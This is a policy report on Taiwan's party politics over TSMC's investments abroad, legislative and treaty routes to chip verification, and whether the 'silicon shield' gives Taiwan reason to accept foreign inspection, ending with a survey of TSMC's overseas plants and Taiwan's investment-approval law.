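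The argument became much sharper in March 2025, when TSMC's chief executive, C.C. Wei, announced a large new investment in the United States beside President Trump. Fu Kun-chi, the KMT's legislative leader, asked where Taiwan's security would be if TSMC became the "American Semiconductor Manufacturing Company". Former President Ma Ying-jeou accused Lai of "selling" TSMC to Trump, according to Michigan Public's *Taiwanese chip giant's investments in U.S. stir 'silicon shield' security worries*. TVBS News' *KMT demands report on TSMC’s U.S. investment impact* (2025) reports that within days the KMT proposed that the Executive Yuan give the legislature a special report on the investment.

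The government gave two rather different answers. Cho told Fu that the government could not dictate how private companies operate, though the MOEA would assess major investments, Taiwan News reported. Kuo Jyh-huei, then the economics minister, told legislators that his ministry could refuse the investment if it endangered national security, according to another Taiwan News report. Kuo said TSMC had not consulted him directly. A ministry official later said the company had talked to the government beforehand but had not yet applied for approval.

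The same thing happened in July 2026, when TSMC announced a further expansion in the United States. A KMT legislator, Lu Yu-ling, asked the current minister, Kung Ming-hsin, whether the company had submitted its plans and whether officials had reviewed them, as SETN's *台積電加碼赴美惹「掏空台灣」疑慮* (2026) reports. The cabinet called the expansion the company's own decision. It promised that Taiwan would keep the largest capacity, the most advanced technology and the most complete supply chain, according to SETN's *台積電加碼投資美國千億美元！行政院說話了* (2026).

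### What each party argues

The DPP argues that Taiwan is safer when its chip companies grow together with democratic partners. At a press conference two days after the 2025 announcement in Washington, the party described its aim as a "non-red supply chain", meaning one that does not depend on China. Its spokespeople pointed out that TSMC had built plants in Singapore, China, Japan, Germany and the United States since 2001 and was still a Taiwanese company. They also responded to the charge of selling out Taiwan by making it against the KMT. In 2015 the chairman of Tsinghua Unigroup, which was backed by the Chinese state, boasted that he would buy TSMC. According to the DPP, when Ma, then president, was asked about such takeovers, he said that Taiwan should trust China.

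TSMC's record abroad is good evidence against the claim that any foreign plant hollows out the company, but weaker evidence against the KMT's worry about the future, because most of those plants used older technology than its plants in Taiwan. Some people with KMT backgrounds still accept the DPP's strategic point. Jason Hsu, a former KMT legislator, told Michigan Public that Taipei saw the investment as an "insurance policy" and that Taiwan has no shield without American commitments.

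The KMT argues that Taiwan is giving up its best protection in exchange for promises. If the most advanced production moves to Arizona, Washington will have less reason to defend the island, and Taiwan cannot move the plants back. The party also objects to how the decision was made. Ko Ju-chun, a KMT legislator, accepted that such talks happen in private but wanted the government to disclose afterward how TSMC had reached its deal with Trump. TSMC had announced the investment before applying for approval, so even people who supported the investment could reasonably make this complaint.

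The KMT favors closer ties with Beijing and accepts what it calls the 1992 Consensus, a formula under which both sides belong to one China but may differ on what that means. The party's chair, Cheng Li-wun, is outspokenly pro-China. Sacks notes that she is Taiwan's most unpopular major politician and that many KMT candidates kept their distance from her in 2026, so her views are not a reliable guide to how KMT legislators would vote on chips.

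The TPP presents itself as a pragmatic alternative to both large parties. Ko ran for president in 2024 on a promise to combine deterrence with communication across the strait. On TSMC, the party has been closer to the KMT. In December 2025 one of its legislators, Liu Shu-pin, asked whether the government had any mechanism to keep the company's core research in Taiwan, according to TVBS News' *Legislator questions Taiwan’s technology export safeguards* (2025). One legislator's question is weak evidence of the party's position, and the TPP could move in either direction.

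All three parties say they want the most advanced technology to stay in Taiwan. They disagree mostly about which foreign country threatens it. The DPP talks about theft by China, and the KMT about pressure from the United States.

### The KMT chip proposal

On February 24, 2026, the KMT listed a "chip and national security" bill among its 42 priorities for the new legislative session. Wang and Shih (2026) report in *KMT to propose legislative oversight for advanced chip technology exports* that the party's think tank was drafting it. The bill would keep the most advanced research and production in Taiwan, limit the size of factories abroad, and forbid exports to any country without the legislature's approval.

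Some English reports give the KMT proposal the same name as the US Chip Security Act, but the two have almost nothing else in common. The American bill is about where finished chips go, while the KMT wants to control where companies take their chipmaking knowledge and plants.

Its scope is unclear because the party had not published a text by August 2026, and none seems to have appeared since. The ban on "exports" presumably refers to technology, which the party says it wants to keep. If it also covered finished chips, legislators would have to approve where Taiwan's largest export industry ships its products, and the KMT and TPP could block shipments to the United States as well as to China.

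Kung objected within a week, warning that the bill could drive advanced research overseas, harm the industry and weaken the silicon shield it was supposed to protect. He also said existing rules were enough. These remarks come from a short English summary by the analyst Dan Nystedt, which AI Gossip (2026) reposted, so Kung's full reasoning may have been more detailed. The warning about research moving overseas is plausible, since a company that expects a political fight over each foreign plant may start its next research project abroad, before legislators have anything to refuse. But a minister has an obvious interest in saying that his ministry's existing powers are enough.

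The legislature had just expanded those powers. In April 2025, six weeks after TSMC's announcement, it amended Article 22 of the Act for Industrial Innovation. Companies now need approval for certain investments abroad above a set threshold, or for ones that could harm national security or economic development, according to Taipei Times (2025). The amendment passed during the recall campaigns, which suggests that the parties can agree on a chip law when each wants tighter control for its own reasons.

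### Can legislators approve a company's investment?

Dah-Wei Yih, a doctoral researcher in law at the University of Virginia, argues in *The Case Against the Proposed Chip Security Act in Taiwan* (2026) that the constitution is an obstacle to the KMT's plan. Yih makes three legal arguments and a practical one.

The first is about the separation of powers. The constitution gives the legislature the power to make general rules and leaves the executive to apply them to particular cases. The Constitutional Court has held that a statute exceeds the legislature's power if it gives another branch duties the constitution does not authorize, or if it substantially impedes that branch's constitutional work. Reviewing an investment means applying legal criteria to one transaction, which is executive work, so legislators who did it themselves would be doing the ministry's job.

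Yih's second argument concerns TSMC's rights. The court treats the freedom to use and dispose of property as a constitutional right, so officials who restrict it must give notice and a hearing. The Administrative Procedure Act, which sets out these protections, does not apply to the legislature. It is also unclear which court would hear TSMC's appeal if legislators voted against one of its plants.

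Yih considers the third argument perhaps the strongest. The constitution requires legislative consent for matters such as treaties, emergency decrees and senior appointments, where legislators are checking the use of public power. Approving a private company's investment would put them in charge of private affairs.

The KMT could reply that the ministry's permission is also a use of public power. A law that let legislators overturn the ministry's approval, rather than decide on TSMC's application directly, would look more like the checks Yih accepts. The United States offers a partial precedent, because Congress can pass a resolution to block an individual arms sale, although the president can veto the resolution. Yih's first argument would still apply to such a law in Taiwan, but the third would be much weaker.

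The practical argument against legislative review of chip investments is harder to answer. These reviews involve trade secrets, intelligence and technical judgments that can go out of date within months, while legislatures work in public and by bargaining. TSMC could not explain to a committee of party politicians why a plant is safe to build abroad without revealing what it plans to make there.

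Yih suggests that legislators write stricter criteria into the law, require reports from the ministry and use their control over the budget. The KMT could get most of what it wants this way. For example, it could write the N-2 rule into law. This is the government's policy that chip technology used abroad must be two generations behind the best used at home. It would then be a general rule that a future minister could not quietly drop.

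The same distinction applies to chip tracking. A statute requiring every foundry to report its wafer counts to the MOEA would be ordinary lawmaking, but one that let legislators approve each inspection, or each customer's access to the records, would invite the objections Yih raises against the KMT's bill.

### What politicians have said about tracking

No official or legislator comments on chip tracking, location checks or "back doors" in Wang and Shih's report on the KMT bill, Yih's account of the legislature's work on security or PTS's report on the November 2026 export control hearing. The parties' positions on these issues have to be inferred from the debates over exports and investment.

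The DPP would probably support a scheme that it could present as working with democratic partners to keep chips from China. Its legislators have pushed the ministry to move faster on export controls. But Cho's answer to Fu suggests that the government does not like telling TSMC what to do, and requiring the company to open its production records would be more intrusive than anything the government has demanded of it so far.

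The KMT's response would probably depend on who received the data. If TSMC's records went straight to Washington, the KMT could say that the DPP was giving away the company's secrets as well as its factories. A chip registry that the MOEA kept in Taipei would be easier to defend. It would also give the opposition something it has asked for, because records of each plant's output would show whether TSMC's largest and most advanced production stays in Taiwan. Liu asked about much the same thing in December 2025, so the TPP might be interested too.

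Legislators who voted for such a registry would want to see its contents. Yih notes that since 2024 the opposition majority has narrowed the executive's ability to withhold secret information from the legislature. TSMC and its American customers might fear leaks from a registry that legislators could inspect, and a law would need clear rules on who could see a single company's figures.

### An announcement by the ministry

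The quickest route is an announcement under the Foreign Trade Act. The MOEA could add AI chips and servers to its control list for China and require exporters to identify each chip in their permit applications. Kung would need Cho's support and the agreement of the other agencies involved. All answer to Lai's government, so a delay at this stage would come from disagreement inside the DPP administration or from industry lobbying.

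The legislature does not vote on the announcement beforehand, but the opposition can challenge it afterward. Under the law on the legislature's powers, 15 legislators can have a ministry's order sent to a committee for review. If the full legislature then decides that the order conflicts with a statute, or deals with a matter that only a statute may regulate, the ministry has two months to correct or withdraw it, or the order lapses. The KMT and TPP together have enough votes to make that decision.

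A plain list of controlled chips should survive, because Article 13 lets the ministry decide which goods to control. Legislators would also find it awkward to vote to ease AI chip exports to China, especially after the smuggling case in Keelung. The duty to list chip identities is somewhat easier to challenge. An order to report wafer counts and yields would be easy to challenge because the act gives it little support, and KMT legislators could oppose it as overreach without defending sales to China.

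### A new statute

A statute could require those reports and give officials a right to enter plants. Either the cabinet or a group of legislators could propose it. The Procedure Committee, where the opposition has a majority, would then have to put the bill on the agenda. After that, the bill would need to get through committee review, negotiations between the parties and a final vote. The opposition could vote the bill down or keep it off the agenda until January 2028, when the current legislature's term ends and unfinished bills lapse.

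The DPP could pass the law with either eight TPP votes or the KMT's agreement, but it would probably have to offer something in return. The KMT would probably ask for a larger role for the legislature in TSMC's investments abroad, which Kung has already rejected. Going by the Article 22 amendment, the DPP might instead offer a smaller concession, in which the ministry keeps making the decisions but has to follow stricter criteria and report more to legislators.

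The opposition could also pass a reporting law against the government's wishes, for instance as part of the KMT's chip bill. The cabinet could send the law back to the legislature, where the opposition could uphold it with its 62 votes. Cho could then refuse to countersign it. Even if he signed, the MOEA would have to write the detailed rules and collect the reports, and it could delay both if it disliked the law.

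TSMC has no vote in the legislature, but neither party wants to be responsible for hurting it. The government is its largest shareholder, with about 6 percent, which is too little to control the company. If TSMC said publicly that a reporting law would drive customers to Samsung or Intel, the law's supporters would find it hard to get the 57 votes needed to pass it. If the company asked only for limits on who could see the data, it would probably get them.

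### An agreement to admit foreign inspectors

An agreement with the United States or an international body would need consent from the most parties. Lai's government would have to negotiate it, and the foreign side would have to accept its terms. Under Taiwan's treaty law, an agreement that directly affects people's rights or requires a change in domestic law counts as a treaty, whatever its title, and the legislature must approve it. An agreement that let foreigners examine a private company's plant would almost certainly qualify. Yih's objection would not help the government here, because the constitution gives legislators the power to approve treaties.

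The ART is a discouraging precedent because the legislature has apparently still not approved it. The US Supreme Court struck down Trump's global tariffs in the same month that Taiwan signed the agreement. Opposition parties immediately questioned how the ruling affected it, and Cho said Taiwan's negotiators were trying to keep it intact, Taipei Times reported. An inspection agreement would offer Taiwan no tariff cut in return, and the KMT could attack it with the same words it used about TSMC's investment in Arizona.

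The parties would also have to agree on the law to put the agreement into effect. If they approved the agreement but not the law, foreign inspectors could have the government's permission to come to Hsinchu but no right to enter TSMC's buildings there.

At the November hearing, Hsueh Ching-wen, a trade scholar at National Chengchi University, suggested technical cooperation with foreign partners against smuggling as an easier route than insisting on an international agreement. He was talking about exports, but the idea could extend to factories. TSMC could invite an outside auditor to check its chip counts under a private contract, with the MOEA's approval and without a vote in the legislature. The arrangement would last only as long as TSMC wanted, and the auditor would see only what the company agreed to show.

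## Does the "silicon shield" give Taiwan a reason to accept or refuse verification?

The "silicon shield" refers to two reasons for China not to attack Taiwan. China would lose chips its own economy needs, and the United States would go to war to protect its supply. Verification could strengthen one of these reasons and weaken the other, so Taiwanese politicians could reasonably argue either that foreign inspectors at TSMC would make a Chinese attack more likely or that they would make it less likely.

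### From a newspaper column to a "sacred mountain"

Craig Addison, a journalist in Hong Kong, made the original case for the silicon shield in *A 'Silicon Shield' Protects Taiwan From China* (2000), a column for the International Herald Tribune. Taiwan had become the world's third-largest producer of information technology hardware, and American companies such as IBM, Dell and Cisco depended on Taiwanese suppliers, including TSMC. Addison concluded that China would have to "think long and hard" before attacking, and that American military action to protect Taiwan was "highly probable". The column compared this with the 1991 Gulf War, which Addison thought had more to do with Kuwait's oil than its freedom.

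A longer version appeared in the Taipei Times in May 2001, shortly after President George W. Bush said that the US military would protect Taiwan. Addison now called American intervention "certain" and said business interests would help bring it about. More than 300 American chip designers bought over half their wafers from Taiwanese foundries, and executives such as Michael Dell could press Bush to act. Addison did not argue in either column that China itself would run short of chips. Denny Roy of the East-West Center in Honolulu described that argument in Asia Times in 2025 as an updated version of the theory.

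In an article for Foreign Affairs, President Tsai Ing-wen called the chip industry "a 'silicon shield' that allows Taiwan to protect itself and others" from authoritarian attempts to disrupt supply chains, according to the text in the Presidential Office's *President Tsai publishes article in Foreign Affairs on Taiwan's democracy* (2021). Her claim is vaguer than Addison's. She did not say that chips would bring in the American navy, and she presented the industry as a service to other countries. Her successor, Lai Ching-te, also emphasizes reliability. In October 2026 he said that the world would rely more and more on Taiwan's chipmaking and its trusted supply chain, according to Focus Taiwan's *AI demand highlights Taiwan's semiconductor capabilities* (2026).

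TSMC's Chinese nickname is 護國神山 (*huguo shenshan*), the "sacred mountain that protects the country". People first used it for the Central Mountain Range, which weakens typhoons before they reach west coast cities. In May 2026 the National Cultural Memory Bank, a government website, applied the name to the whole chip industry and translated it as "Protective Mountain Range (Taiwan Silicon Shield)".

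TSMC also protects Taiwan economically. In a December 2025 presentation, Shih Jun-ji, an economist and former vice premier, said TSMC made up 43 percent of the value of Taiwan's stock market. By his figures, it paid taxes equal to more than a fifth of Taiwan's annual corporate income tax revenue. Even a minister who thought chips had no effect on Beijing would have good reason to keep inspectors from disrupting TSMC's work.

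### If China would lose its own chips

In the version based on China's own losses, Beijing holds back because an attack would destroy a source of chips that its economy needs. The threat of those losses, together with the other costs of a war, deters an attack when

G < W + C

*G* is what Chinese leaders expect to gain by attacking, *W* is the harm they expect from the war, and *C* is the value to them of the chips they would lose. All three are on one scale and reflect the leaders' own judgment, so *G* includes political gains such as unification. The numbers in this table are invented, because nobody outside the leadership knows the real values.

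| Invented case | Gain (*G*) | War costs (*W*) | Chip losses (*C*) | *W* + *C* | Does China hold back? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| China can buy Taiwan's best chips | 100 | 80 | 30 | 110 | Yes |
| Export controls cut off the best chips | 100 | 80 | 10 | 90 | No |
| Same controls, but a costlier war | 100 | 120 | 10 | 130 | Yes |
| No controls, but Beijing wants Taiwan more | 150 | 80 | 30 | 110 | No |

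The chips decide the outcome only if the expected gain lies between *W* and *W* + *C*. With the numbers in the top row, that range runs from 80 to 110. If the gain is below 80, the prospect of war is enough to deter China without the chips, and if it is above 110, losing the chips as well is not enough to deter it. Export controls that cut the chip losses to 10 shrink the range to between 80 and 90. People who believe in the shield and people who dismiss it may therefore agree that China would miss the chips, but disagree about how much China wants Taiwan or how damaging a war would be.

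The inequality also assumes that China could not capture the factories and run them. Mark Liu, then TSMC's chairman, said in 2022 that an invasion would leave them "non-operable", according to the Taipei Times. He had an interest in saying so, but the factories depend on foreign machines, materials and software, and the governments that control these supplies would probably cut them off.

China relies on Taiwan for many of its chips. Roy estimates that it gets about a third of its semiconductors there. In 2023 the Stimson Center, a Washington think tank, estimated that Taiwan supplies about 70 percent of the chips that China's consumer electronics and car industries need. It valued Taiwan's chip exports to the mainland in 2021 at $155 billion. These estimates measure different things, but both sources cover mostly ordinary chips, which American limits on AI chips don't restrict. Export controls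 have therefore reduced China's stake in Taiwan's factories but not removed it.

### If the United States would fight for its supply

American dependence on Taiwan enters the inequality through the cost of war, which has two parts:

W = H + pU

*H* is the cost to China of fighting Taiwan alone, *p* is the probability, in Beijing's judgment, that the United States would intervene, and *U* is the extra cost if it did. If *H* is 50, *U* is 100 and *p* is 0.3, the expected cost of the war to China is 80, as in the top two rows of the table. If the United States became more dependent on Taiwan's chips and Beijing raised *p* to 0.5, the cost would rise to 100. Even with export controls in place, the total would be 110, again more than the expected gain. Greater American dependence on Taiwan's chips can therefore make up for the deterrence lost when China depends on them less.

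Deterrence depends on Beijing's estimate of *p* rather than its actual value. If Chinese leaders believed that Washington would fight for TSMC, they could be deterred even if Washington had privately decided to stay out.

Some evidence suggests that the chips have won Taiwan support, but it falls well short of showing that anyone would fight for them. *Is the Silicon Shield Real?*, a 2024 Domino Theory article based on interviews in Taiwan, counts at least 41 notifications to Congress of arms sales to Taiwan since TSMC began discussing a factory in Arizona in 2017, compared with 27 in the decade before. But relations between Washington and Beijing also deteriorated in those years, which could explain the increase on its own, and selling weapons to Taiwan does not commit the United States to fight.

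Addison's historical example has a similar weakness. When China fired missiles into the Taiwan Strait in 1996, the United States sent two aircraft carrier groups to the area, which Addison took partly as a warning not to disrupt Taiwan's exports. But the US Navy had also gone to the strait in 1950, 37 years before TSMC existed. Chien-Huei Wu of Academia Sinica, Taiwan's national academy, told Domino Theory that the American interest in Taiwan is about global leadership. Taiwan's fall would bring China into direct confrontation with Japan, an American ally, and damage American credibility.

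Some American officials have cited this dependence as a reason not to rely on Taiwan. In September 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick asked how he could get chips to protect Taiwan if Taiwan made 95 percent of them. Roy answers that American forces would fight with weapons they already have. An F-35 fighter takes 18 months to build and a destroyer takes five years, so a chip shortage would not hurt the military until later in a war. This seems right for a short war, but a long one would use up missiles that the United States would struggle to replace.

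The Stimson Center describes the chip industry as one of Taiwan's greatest strategic assets, but not one that makes the island invincible. Its *All-In on AI* asks whether the silicon shield could become an "AI shield". If it did, verification would apply to the products that give Washington the most reason to care about Taiwan.

### Doubts about Beijing's motives

Many critics think Chinese leaders want Taiwan for reasons that have little to do with chips. Wu expects nationalism and national pride would decide the matter. Liu, then TSMC's chairman, said in 2023 that semiconductors would neither cause nor prevent a Chinese invasion.

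Roy offers Hong Kong as a precedent. In the early 1980s, many observers expected Beijing to extend Britain's lease because Hong Kong made so much money for China. Beijing took the territory back in 1997, and from 2020 it dismantled civil liberties there at some risk to the economy. This is good evidence that Beijing will accept economic losses for political control. But Britain handed Hong Kong over without a fight, so Chinese leaders did not have to consider a war with the United States as well as a loss of trade.

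Political motives do not make costs irrelevant either. They raise *G*, perhaps so far that the chips no longer matter, but a leader who attacks Taiwan to stay in power would also worry that an economic collapse could end their rule. It is hard to conclude more without knowing what Chinese leaders say to one another. The Taipei Times reviewer of Addison's documentary about the shield complained that it had "no insight from the Beijing end at all".

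### A target or a trap

Export controls have weakened one half of the silicon shield doctrine, the idea that China's own losses would deter it from invading. An opinion article in the Taipei Times warned in December 2022 that a complete cutoff from advanced chips could leave China "with nothing to lose by invading". That is an exaggeration, because China still buys plenty of ordinary chips from Taiwan, but it has less to lose than it did before 2022. The scholars whom Domino Theory interviewed generally considered this half of the doctrine outdated.

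The same controls could give China a reason to attack. In *Taiwan's Silicon Shield Is Turning Into a Target* (2025), Aidan Powers-Riggs and Sam Bresnick, policy researchers in Washington, point out that the United States relies on Taiwan's chips for its lead in AI. If Chinese leaders believed this lead was about to become permanent, they might attack to cut off the supply. Roy describes another possible motive, securing the chips for China.

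Damage to the factories would defeat a Chinese attempt to obtain their chips, but not an attempt to deny those chips to the United States. Elbridge Colby, now a senior Pentagon official, said in 2023 that the United States should destroy TSMC's plants if China took the island. Such a threat might discourage China from trying to capture the plants, but it would not discourage an attack meant to stop their production.

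To include the motive of denial, add a term *D* for what China would gain by depriving the United States of chips:

G + D < W + C

If *D* is 25 in the top row of the table, the expected gain rises to 125 and China no longer holds back, even though it can still buy Taiwan's best chips. Whenever *D* is larger than *C*, the chips increase the danger unless they also make American intervention more likely.

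Powers-Riggs and Bresnick do not predict such an attack. They expect politics to remain Beijing's main consideration and note that Chinese leaders may think American talk of human-level AI is overblown. The motive would also weaken as the United States makes more of its own chips, though they doubt this will make it meaningfully independent of Taiwan's chips before 2030. The Heritage Foundation's *Taiwan's Semiconductor Dilemma* goes further, describing a growing view that the concentration of chipmaking in Taiwan provokes China more than it deters it.

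Some Americans worry that the shield could draw their country into a war. In *Don't let Taiwan's silicon shield become a US silicon trap* (2026), Lyle Goldstein argues that protecting TSMC's plants cannot justify a war with a nuclear-armed China. He compares TSMC's American investment to a bribe meant to make Washington defend the island. Goldstein's readers might conclude that the United States should depend less on Taiwan. Vivek Ramaswamy, then a Republican presidential candidate, had already reached that conclusion in 2023, when he suggested that the United States could stop defending Taiwan once it no longer needed the island's chips.

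Taiwanese critics have their own reasons to distrust the idea of a silicon shield. *There is no such thing as a "silicon shield."* (Taipei Times, 2025) argues that it would be better for foreigners to care about Taiwan than to feel that Taiwan is using technology to force them onto its side, and asks what would happen if another technology made its chips obsolete. Jason Hsu, the former KMT legislator, told Domino Theory that the "sacred mountain" label hurts TSMC because people interpret every little move it makes as geopolitics. They would surely interpret an inspection agreement the same way.

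### How verification might strengthen the shield

The best argument for accepting verification is that it would give other governments one more reason to keep Taiwan safe. They would rely on its factories for trusted information about how many AI chips exist and who first received them, as well as for the chips themselves.

Evidence supports part of this argument. Liu, a political scientist at Taiwan's National Sun Yat-sen University, calls Taiwan's "trusted supplier" status a strategic asset that depends on political alignment with the United States and compliance with its export controls. The United States already rewards that trust, for example by letting designers headquartered in Taiwan apply for authorized status under the Foundry Due Diligence Rule. Taiwan can also lose that trust. If more cases like the one in Keelung came to light and Taipei had refused to let anyone track the chips,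 members of Congress could reasonably question its alignment with the United States.

A checkpoint is less certain to give Taiwan influence. Liu draws on research by the political scientists Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman into countries that control the hubs of a network. Such a country can deny others access (the "chokepoint" effect) or collect information about everyone who uses the hub (the "panopticon" effect). A chip registry in Taipei would give Taiwan some of this second power, but only if Taiwan kept the records. This is an inference, because Liu does not discuss chip tracking. If TSMC sent its figures straight to BIS, Washington would have the information and Taiwan would gain little influence.

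The last step of the argument is speculation. There is no evidence that a country would be more willing to fight for Taiwan because a registry was there, and a copy of the records kept in another country could survive a war. The checkpoint would add to the silicon shield only if new chips still came mainly from Taiwan, since an attack would then stop both the production of chips and the counting of them.

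Verification might also make Taiwan less of a target if it were part of an agreement that limited AI development in both the United States and China. Reliable chip counts could reassure Beijing that the United States was not secretly building a decisive advantage. That would reduce *D*, the gain from cutting off the American supply. A scheme that only enforced American export controls would not reassure Beijing, and it could increase *D* by helping to preserve the American lead. This benefit is speculative too, because no such agreement exists and China would have to trust a count made in Taiwan, whose government it refuses to recognize.

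### How verification might weaken it

TSMC's customers hand over their most valuable designs because they trust the company and Taiwanese law to protect them. Park's *Law as a Silicon Shield* treats the law as part of the shield. Taiwan's Trade Secrets Act makes it a crime to steal manufacturing processes, and prosecutors have used it, together with the National Security Act, against people accused of trying to take 2 nm technology. An inspector who leaked production data could undermine some of that protection. If customers then moved orders elsewhere, the world would need Taiwan less.

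How serious this is depends on what the inspector sees. Wafer counts and yields are commercially sensitive, but they would not teach a competitor how to make the chips, as the machines' detailed settings might. A scheme could collect the counts and keep inspectors away from the settings, and the laws Park describes could help punish leaks. Good evidence shows that confidentiality matters to TSMC's business, but we can only guess whether a well-designed inspection would drive customers away, and they would have few other chipmakers to turn to.

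Taiwanese officials have used the chips to bargain as well as to deter. In 2023 Joseph Wu, then foreign minister, said he hoped that countries trying to attract TSMC would also think about Taiwan's situation. A year later, Jason Hsu suggested that Taiwan use American demand for TSMC to negotiate a trade agreement. Taiwan would have less to bargain with if Washington or an international body could decide which shipments left the island.

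The objection is strong against a scheme that lets foreigners veto shipments, but much weaker against one that only lets them count chips. Both versions of deterrence depend on Taiwan's factories being hard to replace, not on Taiwan controlling where its chips go, and counting chips does not make the factories easier to replace. Taiwan could also ask for weapons or a firmer promise of support in return for access, so verification might increase its bargaining power, at least at first.

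Effective tracking would stop some of the AI chips that smugglers now take to China, so China would have less to lose from a war. But the effect on its total trade with Taiwan would be small. Tavenner cites an estimate that smugglers moved 450,000 chips into China in 2024 and 2025. At an assumed price of $30,000 each, those chips would be worth about $6.75 billion a year, or about 4 percent of the $155 billion in chips that Taiwan sent to the mainland in 2021. The chips matter more to Chinese AI companies than their price suggests, because those companies can't easily buy anything as good, although many of them have already adapted to an uncertain supply.

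The inequality gives a rough way to weigh this loss against a gain in American support. Tracking leaves the total cost of an attack no lower if

U × (rise in *p*) ≥ fall in *C*

With the invented numbers, suppose that tracking cuts China's chip losses from 10 to 5. Beijing's estimate of the chance of American intervention would have to rise from 30 to 35 percent to make up for it. A war with the United States would do China so much damage that a modest increase in expected American support could outweigh a fairly large drop in China's dependence on Taiwan's chips. Nobody knows whether verification would produce even a modest increase.

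### Acting on the doctrine without proof

In October 2025 Vice Premier Cheng Li-chiun rejected Lutnick's proposal that Taiwan move half of its chipmaking to the United States. Roy attributes her refusal to the Taiwanese belief in a "silicon shield", the idea that the world's reliance on Taiwan's chips protects the island. The cabinet's promise in July 2026 to keep TSMC's most advanced technology in Taiwan fits the same belief. Economic interest would have been reason enough for either decision, but belief in the shield made both easier to defend in public.

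In April 2025, a board member of TSMC's education and culture foundation cited Ukraine while urging the public to reconsider its faith in the silicon shield, according to TVBS News' *TSMC official warns against over-reliance on silicon shield* (2025). Politicians still use the phrase, and a legislator who opposed inspections could use it without showing that inspectors would make an attack more likely.

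The present government appears to put more weight on American support than on China's dependence on Taiwanese chips. If it thought that this dependence kept the island safe, it would have a reason to keep selling China chips. Instead it has listed Huawei and SMIC, and it plans to make unlicensed exports of AI chips to China a crime, though pressure from Washington and the trade agreement also explain these decisions.

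A government that thinks this way would probably worry less that verification would reduce China's access to chips than that production records could help the United States do without Taiwan. It would therefore accept a request from Washington for shipment totals and chip identities more readily than a request for details of how TSMC makes the chips, especially if the records stayed in Taipei.

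## How do TSMC's factories abroad change who can set the rules?

A government can send inspectors into a chip factory only on its own territory, so each plant TSMC opens abroad gives the host government that power. The US government already has this power over the AI chips TSMC makes in Arizona. Based on forecasts from TSMC and Taiwan's government, a rule that applied only in Arizona would eventually cover between a seventh and two fifths of new AI chips. The US could use such a rule to verify many chips, but not to count all of them.

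### From $12 billion to $265 billion

TSMC announced its first Arizona fab in May 2020, at a planned cost of $12 billion. It raised the figure to $40 billion in December 2022, when it added a second fab, and to $65 billion in April 2024, when it added a third. In March 2025 it pledged another $100 billion for three more fabs, two advanced packaging plants and a research center. Taipei Times reported that Trump said the pledge would let the company "avoid paying tariffs".

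C.C. Wei, TSMC's chairman and chief executive, announced a further $100 billion investment in Arizona on TSMC's *Q2 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026) in July, bringing the total to $265 billion. Focus Taiwan's *TSMC announces additional US$100 billion investment in Arizona* (2026) reported that the money would pay for four wafer fabs as well as packaging plants. But on the call Wei spoke of "four or more" fabs and told an analyst that this number included packaging.

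Wei gave no schedule and said the pace would depend on the market and on customers. TSMC's worldwide capital budget for 2026 is $60 billion to $64 billion, so the Arizona total equals more than four years of spending at that rate. Wei said on the October earnings call that TSMC was also assessing sites in Texas, according to Wallstreetcn's Chinese transcript.

### What each plant makes

| Plant | Technology | Volume production |
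|---|---|---|
| Arizona, first fab | 4 nm | Since late 2024 |
| Arizona, second fab | 3 nm | Planned for the third quarter of 2027 |
| Arizona, third fab | 2 nm and newer | By 2030, under the 2024 schedule |
| Arizona, first packaging plant | Advanced packaging | No date |
| Kumamoto, Japan, first fab | Image sensors and other specialty chips | Since late 2024 |
| Kumamoto, second fab | 3 nm | Planned for 2028 |
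| Dresden, Germany | 28 to 12 nm, mostly for cars | No date; under construction |
| Hsinchu and Kaohsiung, Taiwan | 2 nm | Since late 2025 |
| Tainan, Taiwan, two new fabs | 3 nm | Planned for early 2027 and early 2028 |

Nvidia and AMD use the first Arizona fab, according to *Now official*, an article from the German technology publisher heise. Wei told investors on TSMC's *Q4 2025 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026) that the fab's yields were almost equal to those in Taiwan. TSMC has since brought the second fab forward from 2028. Producing abroad still costs more, and the company expects its foreign plants to reduce its gross margin by nearly 2 percentage points in 2026, rising to 3 to 4 points in the next few years.

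Packaging is further behind. In January 2026 TSMC was still applying for permits to build its first packaging plant in Arizona. A major partner had already begun construction there, according to a summary by Roadshowing. This is presumably Amkor, an American company that agreed in 2024 to package chips for TSMC's Arizona customers. In July Wei said packaging capacity was so tight that it was limiting customers' growth, and he welcomed competition from Intel's rival technology. Meanwhile, TSMC is building a packaging cluster in Chiayi, Taiwan, on a site that the county expects to complete by 2031, according to Qin and Yang's *TSMC Expands Advanced Packaging Capacity in Southern Taiwan*.

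Taiwan is also getting most of the new plants. In October Wei said TSMC would build 13 advanced fabs and packaging plants in Taiwan over the next few years, and five or six abroad. IntelliNews' *Taiwan's TSMC building 25 chip and packaging plants this year* (2026) gives a worldwide total of 25, also with 13 in Taiwan. Taiwan's share is therefore between about half and three quarters, depending on the count.

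### What Article 22 says

Before the April 2025 amendment, Article 22 of the Act for Industrial Innovation already required government approval for any investment abroad above NT$1.5 billion (about $46 million). TSMC would have needed permission to invest in Arizona even without the amendment.

The amendment moved the grounds for refusal from lower-level regulations into the act itself. According to Tom's Hardware's *Taiwan's government strengthens 'silicon shield'*, the authorities can refuse an investment that would compromise national security, damage the economy, violate treaty obligations or cause a major unresolved labor dispute. They can also approve only part of a plan or attach conditions. If a problem appears later, they can order the company to correct it and, in serious cases, revoke the approval. The ministry was to set the amendment's starting date after revising the detailed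 regulations.

The new fines are small. A company that ignores an order to correct a violation faces up to NT$10 million (about $308,000) each time, which is about a minute of TSMC's revenue. Refusing to approve a fab is a much stronger tool, but mainly before construction starts. If Taiwan's government revoked its approval of a fab already running in Phoenix, TSMC would be in trouble in Taiwan, but Taiwanese officials couldn't shut the fab down.

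None of these provisions specifies how far TSMC's technology abroad must lag behind its technology in Taiwan. Heise describes the amendment's wording as general, and the rule about generations comes from ministers' statements about how they will use their power to approve investments. When the amendment passed, Premier Cho Jung-tai confirmed an "N-1" rule, under which TSMC could use technology abroad that was one generation behind its best at home. By December 2025 the government was reaffirming an N-2 rule, according to DIGITIMES's *TSMC's US expansion stirs security debate as Taiwan government reaffirms N-2 rule*. Either the government tightened the policy in those eight months or officials described the same policy differently. Because the rule is a policy and not a law, the government can change it without a vote.

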